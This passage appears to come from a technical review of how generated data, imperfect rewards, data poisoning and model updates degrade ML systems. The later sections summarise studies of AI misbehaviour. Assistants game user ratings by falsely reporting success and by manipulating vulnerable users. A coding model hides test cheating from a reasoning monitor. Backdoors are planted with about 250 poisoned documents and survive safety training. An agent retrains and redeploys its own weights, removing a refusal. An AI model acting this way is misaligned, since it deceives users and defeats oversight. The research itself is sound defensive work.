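Replay, penalties and adapters preserve whatever a model has learned, including its mistakes, but they do not protect it from new data that misrepresent the task. Researchers have created such data to study their effects, using text written by earlier models, feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour, and documents planted by an attacker.

### Nine generations of generated text

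Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with an experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on that data set and used it to generate another, and so on for nine generations. They gave every generation the same test on real Wikipedia text.

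The test measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations trained only on generated text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. This was still far below 115, so they had learned part of the task.

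In a second version of the experiment, each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. Shumailov and colleagues attribute this to the retained data. However, the models in this version also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping original data.

Over successive generations, the generated text became less varied, as more of it consisted of passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. A small share became very unlikely under the first model, because errors from one generation entered the training data of the next. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with partly invented churches. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases did not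 help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text from the models using *beam search*, keeping only the five most likely partial continuations at each step. This probably made the loss of variety worse than random sampling would have.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such experiments discard the old data after each round, whereas real training sets usually grow. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. After each round, the newest model generated a data set of the same size, which replaced all earlier data in one series of experiments and was added to it in the other. Each new model started from random weights.

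The table gives the loss on held-out stories for the first model, which saw only the original data, and for the fourth.

| Model | First model | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, cautious sampling | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| The same, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 3.21 | 2.28 |
| Llama 2, 12 million weights | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
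| Llama 2, 42 million weights | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

"Cautious sampling" means sampling at a low *temperature*, which makes likely words even more likely. It badly damaged the models when generated stories replaced the old ones, raising the loss to 9.85 by the tenth model. When the generated stories were added to the old ones instead, it made almost no difference.

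Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the data set grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories. The smallest model's loss still rose, to 2.18, which shows that a larger quantity of generated text could not replace the original stories.

The falling losses in the last column could come from extra training rather than from the generated stories, since the fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first and so made about four times as many updates. In the runs with a fifth of the stories, three passes through the original stories alone brought the loss down to 1.99, well below the 2.28 that accumulation achieved with more updates. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), citing work by Kazdan and colleagues, likewise reports that accumulating generated data leaves the final model worse than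 one trained purely on real data. The "original" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results support keeping the first data set even if a model wrote it.

Accumulation worked less well for pictures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image generators on photographs of faces. With replacement, the generators eventually produced more or less a single face. With accumulation, the error rose much more slowly but kept rising, and details such as glasses disappeared from new faces. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them. As with spurious forgetting in language models, the knowledge was still in the weights but had become less likely to appear in the output.

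### What counts as collapse

Some of the dispute is over the definition of model collapse. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some require the error to grow without limit, while others count any increase. Others look for the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented content. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

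Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure in large models trained on the web, because old pages stay online and developers keep improving their filters. They do expect models to lose rare cases, though they cannot say how many or how fast. Their assessment is not neutral, since two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation experiments.

Their reassurance applies less well to a deployed model that trains continually. They call it unrealistic to discard all old data after each round, but a company that fine-tunes its support assistant every Sunday on the past week's replies does this. They also point out that no leading model they knew of had started from its predecessor's weights, but this is normal in continued training. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter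 language model on Wikipedia text and carrying its weights from round to round. Training degenerated when all the data were generated and stayed stable when 10% of each round's data were real.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case on the other side in *Strong Model Collapse*, where they prove that in a regression problem (predicting a number from other numbers), as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. A similar thing can happen with a simple average. If real tickets take 10 minutes on average and the average in generated records is 12, a mixture with 1% generated records averages 10.02. Collecting more of the same mixture reduces the random error but never removes the extra 0.02 minutes. How much this remaining error matters depends on its size, and here it is too small to notice.

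These results are compatible. Training only on the latest outputs damages a model, and keeping real data limits the damage, though some can remain. Researchers disagree about whether limited damage should be called "collapse" and how much of it would occur in a large model.

In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) take the pessimistic view that collapse is nearly irreversible. Their review is a poor guide to the dispute because it attaches the accumulation paper's title to the *Nature* paper and never discusses the difference between the two. It is more useful as a catalogue of remedies. The studies it covers support adding real images in every round of training an image generator, and sampling more generously so that rare outputs survive. Others propose watermarks, which are hidden marks in generated content that let a filter find it later.

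Xie and Hu also recommend limiting the share of synthetic data to 60–90% for low-risk creative work, 30–50% for models that follow instructions, and 10% or less for medical, legal or financial reasoning. They cite no experiment for these figures and ran none themselves. Their monitoring plan is sensible but also untested. It tracks performance on rare cases and the variety of words in the output. When these fall below a threshold, it cuts the synthetic share, adds real data and finally returns to an earlier checkpoint.

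### Generated text with an outside source

Many developers now deliberately train on generated text, and it often helps. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages gave no advantage.

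Textbooks that a model had written from scratch were riskier than rephrased web pages. A model trained only on these textbooks did notably worse than one trained on web pages. When they made up one-third of the training mixture, they began to help after about 20 billion tokens, but at two-thirds they did harm. The difference from rephrased pages may arise because a model writing from scratch can use only what it has already learned, without the human author's knowledge that a rephrased page retains.

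*It's All Training* (2026) trained models entirely on text generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its models trailed Qwen3-0.6B by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and by 0.7 points on open-ended ones, after training on at least 80 times less text. They were weaker on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. If every generated question has a confident answer, a model learns always to answer, so a fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply.

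Both studies covered a single round, using text generated by an outside model. They show that generated data can be useful, but they did not test what happens when the resulting models generate the training data for later models.

### Reviewing outputs before training on them

A company can also check its model's outputs and train only on those that pass. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. In each round, a code-writing model produced a pool of programs and then trained on 5,000 selected by a filter. Some filters were external, such as checking whether the program compiled, and others used the model's own judgement. One series of rounds had no filter.

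Filtering a model's programs improves the training data only if the reviewer accepts correct programs at a higher rate than faulty ones. Suppose 60% of the programs are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the faulty ones. About 82% of the accepted programs are then correct, so training on them should help. If the reviewer becomes lenient and accepts 95% of both kinds, only 60% of the accepted programs are correct, the same share as before filtering.

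In the clearest case of failed self-review, the model approved more and more of its own programs while its scores on programming tests fell. Song and colleagues call this rubber-stamping. External checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but every version of repeated training ended below its starting point. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing. The external checks were automatic stand-ins for human review, so the experiment doesn't show how well human reviewers would do.

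*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting data with a good enough verifier can prevent collapse. This more hopeful conclusion is compatible with the earlier one if the outcome depends on the verifier's quality. In that case, tests that check what a program does should protect a model better than a compiler can.

A model that writes its own training problems tends to write ones it can already solve, and average scores can hide the resulting damage. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method from education research that infers a student's individual skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers. When they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems, it improved at some skills that were already strong, such as questions about money, and got worse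 at weak ones, such as algebra.

The remedy generates new problems in the weak areas and keeps those to which the model gives conflicting but plausible answers. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, the average score on four tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human-written data and 71.5% with a standard self-generation method. These gains are small, and they depended on a stronger model, which checked the answers for every method.

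### Finding generated text in a collection

Retaining real data and limiting synthetic data both require telling them apart. Shumailov and colleagues call for developers to share records of where text came from, but add that nobody knows how to track generated text across the web. A single company can track its own data more easily. The support company can label each model-written reply when storing it and record which version of the model wrote it.

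For text without such records, *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whole collections. The test measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It compares the results with those for text written before generative AI became common. The test ranked collections by their degree of contamination, even when the text came from model families that were new to it. A simple threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, but better calibration brought the rate close to the target.

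Screening has not yet been shown to improve training. In a small fine-tuning experiment, contamination did not lower accuracy, so screening had no lost accuracy to recover. Removing more text than was contaminated also risked discarding useful data.

### Optimising an imperfect reward

When a model learns from scores, the scores can be distorted. In a common form of reinforcement learning, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The main model then trains to raise the score the reward model gives its answers.

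Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised for too long against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements were too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the score from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model peaked and then fell.

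One way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Gao and colleagues found that the true score followed the curve

true score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new and original outputs, with the two distributions in the opposite order from the shift that Shenfeld and colleagues measured. The number α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the errors of the reward model take over. The peak is at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the benefit has gone.

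For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, and usually close to it. With invented values of α = 2 and β = 0.5, and a starting score of 0, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The fitted curve for reinforcement learning was d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the best true score at a given distance, and its effect resembled that of stopping early.

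A stopping rule therefore works only with a second measurement that is independent of the reward, because the reward model's own score would never show when to stop. The support company could have experts grade a fixed sample of conversations after each round, keep those grades out of training, and stop training when the grades begin to fall.

Later experiments tested ways to make the reward harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and either penalised answers whose scores differed between models or used only the lowest score. This nearly eliminated the decline in performance with best-of-n sampling, and also with reinforcement learning when they added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that groups of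 reward models helped, but some exploitation remained because all the models made the same mistakes, such as overrating answers formatted as lists. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and performance sometimes began to fall before the first pass through the data was complete.

Human judgments can also be an imperfect reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues asked people to judge answers within a few minutes. Training on human preferences made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks.

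### Training on users' approval

A deployed assistant can collect approval directly from its users, as ChatGPT does with its thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with language models playing the users. The simulated users rated their conversations with the assistant, and training favoured the behaviour that earned the highest ratings. The settings included therapy-style chats, help with bookings and questions about politics.

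The assistants reliably learned to game the ratings. In the booking task, an assistant could claim success after the booking system had returned an error, because users who believed the booking had gone through gave better ratings. In the therapy setting, assistants encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted to hear that their habits were fine.

Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the simulated users susceptible to such tactics. Even when the share was 2%, the assistant learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and to manipulate them, while it behaved properly with everyone else. Spot checks could easily miss this, because at that share more than a third of random samples of 50 conversations will contain no susceptible users. A company would need to test with simulated vulnerable users, or deliberately sample conversations that show signs of vulnerability.

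Two defences had mixed results. One added ordinary safety training between rounds of feedback, and the other used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Each helped in some settings, but in others the assistant learned subtler forms of manipulation that the defence did not catch. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed much of the manipulation.

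The simulated users were more uniform than real people, and the researchers chose settings that rewarded manipulation. The experiment shows that training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in deployed products.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) studied a coding model that sometimes cheated on its tests. A weaker model that read the coding model's written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the coding model eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. A monitor is more trustworthy when its results go to engineers and are not used in the reward.

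### Planted documents

An outsider may also deliberately tamper with training data, which is known as *data poisoning*. This can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the model otherwise behaves normally.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained the models from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more clean text, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much as the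 smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, a simple and easily measured behaviour. The result may not extend to more complicated behaviours, to much larger models or to models that go through extensive safety training afterwards. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. However, in smaller fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. A data check that tolerates a fixed percentage of bad records therefore becomes weaker as the data set grows.

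Further training does not reliably undo the effects of distorted data. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into language models and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors often survived, most persistently in the largest models. In a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) applied a simple classifier to the models' activations, and it predicted almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The researchers had built these backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that ones arising in other ways might be harder to detect.

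Provenance records are useful here mainly after someone discovers an attack. If the support company knows which source supplied each record and which records trained each checkpoint, it can roll back to the last checkpoint trained without data from the suspect source. The company still needs to test the trained model as well as screen the data, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found that harmful training data can pass a safety screen, and Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that some poisoned data have a marked effect only after being mixed with clean data.

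## Experiments on models that depend on each other

A model with sound training data can still get worse when engineers change another model. At the imaginary support desk, the staffing model forecast far too many billing tickets once the classifier became more confident. Retraining the staffing model on the new scores would fix this, since it only has to learn a new multiplier. In other cases, the harm remains even after engineers retrain every downstream model.

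### Self-defeating improvements

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked in *Fixes That Fail* whether improving one model can make a larger system worse. In their setting, engineers replace an upstream model with a version that has a lower loss on a fixed test, then retrain every downstream model on the new outputs using the same training method as before. If at least one downstream model still does worse on its own fixed test, the change is a *self-defeating improvement*.

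The definition assumes that teams train their models separately. Joint training would adjust the upstream model's weights using the downstream model's errors, but this is often impractical. A cloud provider may own the upstream model, or thousands of downstream models with conflicting requirements may depend on it.

To find out how the harm arises, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

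avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Suppose the best possible model for the downstream task would be wrong 2% of the time. The best model limited to the upstream model's output is wrong 5% of the time, so the *upstream error* is 3 percentage points. The best model of the simple type the engineers chose is wrong 6% of the time, which adds an *approximation error* of 1 point. Training on a limited set of examples produces a model that is wrong 8% of the time, so the *estimation error* is 2 points.

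A better upstream model can increase any of these. Upstream error rises if the new output leaves out something the downstream task needs. For example, an image model might get better at separating cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same numerical description, which would leave a downstream model unable to tell the breeds apart.

Approximation error rises if the downstream model is too simple to use the better output. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the upstream model predicts the position of each point on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes of points with a straight line. When the positions become more accurate, separating the classes requires a curved boundary, so the straight line makes more mistakes than before. Estimation error rises if the downstream model can represent a suitable boundary but needs more examples to find it. In their illustration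 of this, the downstream model can draw curves but has only six labelled points to learn from.

### Errors that cancel

A system with two upstream models can also fail because the best version of one depends on the mistakes of the other. Wu and colleagues describe a downstream classifier that had learned to make perfect predictions by combining the outputs of two classifiers with opposite errors. Correcting one of the two removed information that the downstream classifier needed.

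In a numerical version of the support desk example, some tickets go to the billing team and then to the technical team. One model estimates the billing minutes, another estimates the technical minutes, and a third predicts the total from the two estimates. The first two models both misjudge when the handover happens, so one overestimates its team's minutes by the same amount that the other underestimates.

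| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True billing minutes | 10 | 10 |
| True technical minutes | 10 | 6 |
| True total | 20 | 16 |
| Old billing estimate | 12 | 8 |
| Technical estimate | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of the old estimates | 20 | 16 |
| Corrected billing estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Sum after the correction | 18 | 18 |

The old billing estimates are each wrong by 2 minutes, but the totals are exact. Once engineers correct the billing model, the third model receives 10 and 8 as inputs for both tickets. Retraining cannot make it predict 20 for one and 16 for the other, because the inputs are identical. If such tickets are equally common, its average error will be at least 2 minutes.

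An improved model can also become redundant. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, the new version of one upstream classifier makes exactly the same predictions as the other, so the downstream model gets no more information from both than from one. They suggest that advertising systems are prone to such dependencies, since a model that predicts clicks and a model that predicts purchases learn from related events.

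### A better depth model and worse detection

Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. They used KITTI, a public collection of street scenes recorded with paired cameras. An upstream model measures *disparity*, the sideways shift of each point between the left and right images. Simple geometry turns this into distance:

distance = C / disparity

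where C is a constant of the cameras. The software builds a three-dimensional map from these distances, and separate downstream models use it to find cars and pedestrians.

The old upstream model was trained to reduce errors in distance, and the new one to reduce errors in disparity. The new model's loss on a disparity test was 1.21, down from 1.28 for the old one. Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on the output of each version. They scored the detectors by average precision, once using three-dimensional boxes and once using a view from above. Average precision has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false alarms.

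| Target and detector | Boxes, old | Boxes, new | From above, old | From above, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 42.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 50.5 | 48.3 |
| The same, trained only on nearby pedestrians: | | | | |
| Point-RCNN | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 38.8 |
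| Frustum PointNet | 44.1 | 46.1 | 51.8 | 54.0 |

In the main car result, precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 even though the detector had been retrained on the new depth estimates. The drops for cars are only about one point each, and Wu and colleagues report no margin of error, but car detection got worse in all four comparisons.

The paper attributes the result for cars to a rise in upstream error. Distance is C divided by disparity. Suppose C is 400. A car 40 metres away has a disparity of 10, and misjudging it as 9 puts the car at 44.4 metres. A person 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and misjudging it as 39 changes the distance by only about 26 centimetres. Training on distance errors therefore puts the most weight on faraway objects, while training on disparity errors weights the two mistakes equally. The new model was better up close and worse far away, and most cars in the scenes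 are fairly far away. A team that tested its depth model on distance error instead might not have counted the new version as an improvement.

This cannot explain the pedestrian results, because the pedestrian test included only people within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance. Wu and colleagues think the noisier shapes of distant people made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like, increasing approximation or estimation error. When they trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the better depth model improved detection in all four comparisons.

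For Point-RCNN, this removed the harm but produced little gain. The new depth model with nearby pedestrians scored 34.2, about the same as the old depth model with all pedestrians. Frustum PointNet did improve, from 43.0 to 46.1.

Point-RCNN scored 68.1 for cars when given true distances instead of estimates, so better depth estimates could help a great deal if they improved at the distances where the cars are. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, limiting how a model's outputs can change between versions, for example by *calibrating* a classifier so that 80% of tickets with a score of 0.8 for billing belong there. Calibration would have helped the staffing model, whose multiplier depended on the classifier's confidence, but it would not restore information that the new output no longer contains.

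### Backward compatibility

Many downstream components never retrain. Hand-written rules stay fixed, and people adjust slowly to a new version. Both rely on the new model still being right in the cases where the old one was right, a property called *backward compatibility*.

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measure it with two ratios:

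trust compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

error compatibility = cases both versions get wrong / cases the new version gets wrong

Suppose the old ticket classifier routes 800 of 1,000 test tickets correctly and the new one routes 850 correctly, including 740 of the original 800. Trust compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5%. The new classifier misroutes 150 tickets, and the old one also misrouted 90 of them, so error compatibility is 90/150, or 60%. The other 60 are tickets that the old classifier routed correctly, so nobody had reason to check them. Error compatibility is useful for very accurate models, where trust compatibility can be close to 100% even if every remaining mistake is new.

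Srivastava and colleagues used the example of a finance department that looks for fraudulent receipts. One model reads the characters, and a fixed list of rules catches imitations of company names, such as "ZUP" for the drink 7UP. They trained the first character reader on 4,960 clean images. They started the second from the first one's weights, as in continued training, and trained it on 24,800 images. In these images, they swapped a quarter of the labels for easily confused characters, such as the letter o and the digit 0.

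Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but trust compatibility was 89% and error compatibility 71%. Accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit 0 and from 79% to 21% on the capital Z, although the researchers had not swapped any of Z's labels. They calculated from the accuracy on each letter that the chance of misreading "ZUP" rose from 49% to 84.6%. The finance department would therefore miss more frauds after an update that its supplier would see as an improvement.

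Monitoring each class separately does not always reveal such losses. In an experiment on film reviews, Srivastava and colleagues reversed many of the labels on reviews that mentioned comedy. At noise levels between 40% and 47%, the new model became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies. Comedies made up 59.5% of the newly lost cases at the 47% level, compared with 20% without noise. By listing the lost cases, the researchers could find the problem without having to guess that genre mattered.

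Some incompatibility appears even when the data stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Average accuracy was 70.5%, and trust compatibility was 94.5%, meaning that the second model in a pair got wrong about one in eighteen of the examples the first got right. An engineer measuring the effect of new data therefore needs to compare the new errors after an update with those that appear after retraining on the same data.

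### People who work with a model

Bansal and colleagues introduced the idea of backward compatibility in machine learning in a 2019 study of human-AI teams. According to Srivastava and colleagues' summary of the study, a more accurate version of a system can still break users' expectations and trust when it makes errors that the earlier version did not. Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people operating a system may do worse after the system improves.

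Suppose the old ticket classifier makes 100 mistakes a week, 80 of them on tickets in foreign languages. The staff have noticed this and check those tickets by hand, so only 20 misrouted tickets get through. A new version makes only 60 mistakes a week, but 50 are on tickets in English. If the staff still check only the foreign-language tickets, the number of misrouted tickets that get through rises from 20 to 50. The staff could learn the new pattern in time, but frequent updates might change it again before they do.

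Bansal and colleagues proposed a training penalty that counts a mistake more heavily if the old model got the case right:

loss for a case = ordinary loss × (1 + λ) if the old model was right, and ordinary loss otherwise

With λ set to 1, for example, an error on an example the old model got right is penalized twice as heavily as an error on one it got wrong. Srivastava and colleagues tried this on an image classifier after swapping some of the car and truck labels. The penalty improved compatibility and overall accuracy, but accuracy on cars and trucks stayed below the level reached by training on clean labels. The penalty protects the old model's answers that match the training labels, so it is less useful when those labels are wrong.

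Adding a category can also make a classifier worse at the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that a classifier's margin, roughly how far the correct category outscores its rivals, tends to shrink when categories are added. A slight shift in the boundaries between categories can then make a previously secure answer wrong. Protecting the old margins reduces these errors, but the classifier may then learn the new categories poorly. The support company would face this trade-off whenever it opened a new queue.

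### Lost answers in language-model updates

Language models also lose correct answers when they are updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion weights. A *negative flip* is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The share of the old version's correct answers that flip is therefore 100% minus the trust compatibility.

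Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points in the five main updates. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems counted, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of these. On a larger programming test, the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems the old ones had solved. Each update lost at least 8% of the old successes on HumanEval and nearly 6% on the larger test. On a simple factual question, Qwen2.5 had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

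These figures come from one answer per model, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, so a problem that a model would solve only about half the time can count as lost. All the models are small by current standards, and Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The figures are a reason to test individual cases after an update, but a poor estimate of how many answers a leading commercial model would lose.

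A company could limit the damage by keeping the old version running and sending it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal to identify these requests. On a broad multiple-choice exam, low confidence in the new model worked well if they already knew that the old model was right. Among those questions, one that the new model got wrong ranked as riskier than one it still got right 82–85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A deployed system does not know which old answers were right, and without that information the figure fell to 59–63%. For code and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer was often more useful, though the best signal varied between updates.

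When the researchers sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, only one of the highlighted cases produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval (about three problems), and they chose the risk signal after seeing the results. Sending a request back also discards the new model's answer, which may have been right.

Other remedies change the new model itself. *RAGFlip* (2026), which studies queries that stop working after a company replaces the search component of a language-model system, describes two from earlier research. One averages the weights of the old and new models to keep more of the old successes. The other is for models that turn documents into lists of numbers for searching. It trains the new model to produce numbers comparable with the old model's, so the company does not have to reprocess its whole collection.

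### One model in two roles

When two functions share the same weights, a change made for one immediately affects the other. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the AI security company Irregular tested a system in which the same model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The model was *open-weights*, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run or retrain them.

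The application translated ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented. It initially scored 0% on a set of test queries. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular did not mention training, changing weights or deploying a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, tests, training tools and weights, and it could deploy a new model.

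The agent, which served as the company's programmer, traced the wrong answers to the shared model, fine-tuned it to fix its translation of database queries, and deployed the result. This replaced the model behind both the application and future copies of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. More capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less often than they proposed one.

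Irregular also demonstrated two side effects. An updated model could learn sensitive information during training and later reproduce it without access to the source. Agent-run training also removed a refusal that the model had previously learned, which ordinary fine-tuning can also do. These changes affected every service and agent that used the shared weights.

The setting made self-modification easy because one agent had access to everything needed for training and deployment. The experiment shows that an agent can modify itself during routine maintenance, but not how often this happens in companies. Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate even if nobody has authorised the combination. It recommends controls on whether an agent may change the model, and on who evaluates and approves the result before it is deployed.

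A company could apply the first control by letting the agent read the served weights but not overwrite them. Giving the application its own copy of the weights would also prevent repairs to that copy from changing the agent, but the company would have to run two models.

### Merging adapters

Companies can also combine changes that they trained separately. With low-rank adapters, *merging* means adding several small changes to the same original weights. Merging takes no further training, and the merged model needs no router to choose between adapters. But each adapter was trained with the other weights held fixed, and merging changes those weights.

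Suppose the two-weight model from the forgetting example starts with both weights at 0. One adapter learns to answer 1 for the input (1, 1), which moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5). Another, trained separately from the same start, learns to answer 1 for the input (1, 0), which moves them to (1, 0). Each adapter alone answers its own input correctly. Adding both changes gives weights of (1.5, 0.5), and the model now answers 2 for the first input and 1.5 for the second. Halving the changes before adding them gives (0.75, 0.25), with answers of 1 and 0.75, which are much closer to the correct answers. If the second input had been (1, −1), at right angles to the first, adding the full changes would have given the correct answer for both inputs.

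In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) measured how merging adapters into a model affected the abilities it already had. They merged four public adapters, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, into a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | School mathematics | Code | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
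| No merging | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Plain addition | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| Changes halved, then added | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| TIES (drops small changes and settles conflicts of direction) | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |
| DARE (drops changes at random and enlarges the rest) | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |
| MagMax (keeps the largest change to each weight) | 68.5 | 52.4 | 16.8 |

Plain addition lowered scores by 10.5 points on school mathematics and 18.3 points on code. Halving the changes recovered nearly all of the loss in mathematics and most of the loss in code, where a gap of 11 out of 164 problems remained.

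Some of this damage may have come from the mathematics adapter itself rather than from interference between adapters. Its change to the weights was about ten times as large as any of the others. None of the adapters improved school mathematics when Aharon and colleagues applied it alone, and when they searched for the best multiplier for each adapter, they got the best result on a small sample by subtracting half of the mathematics adapter. Halving the changes may have worked partly because it weakened a bad adapter. The experiment is better evidence about how to protect old abilities than about how to combine new ones.

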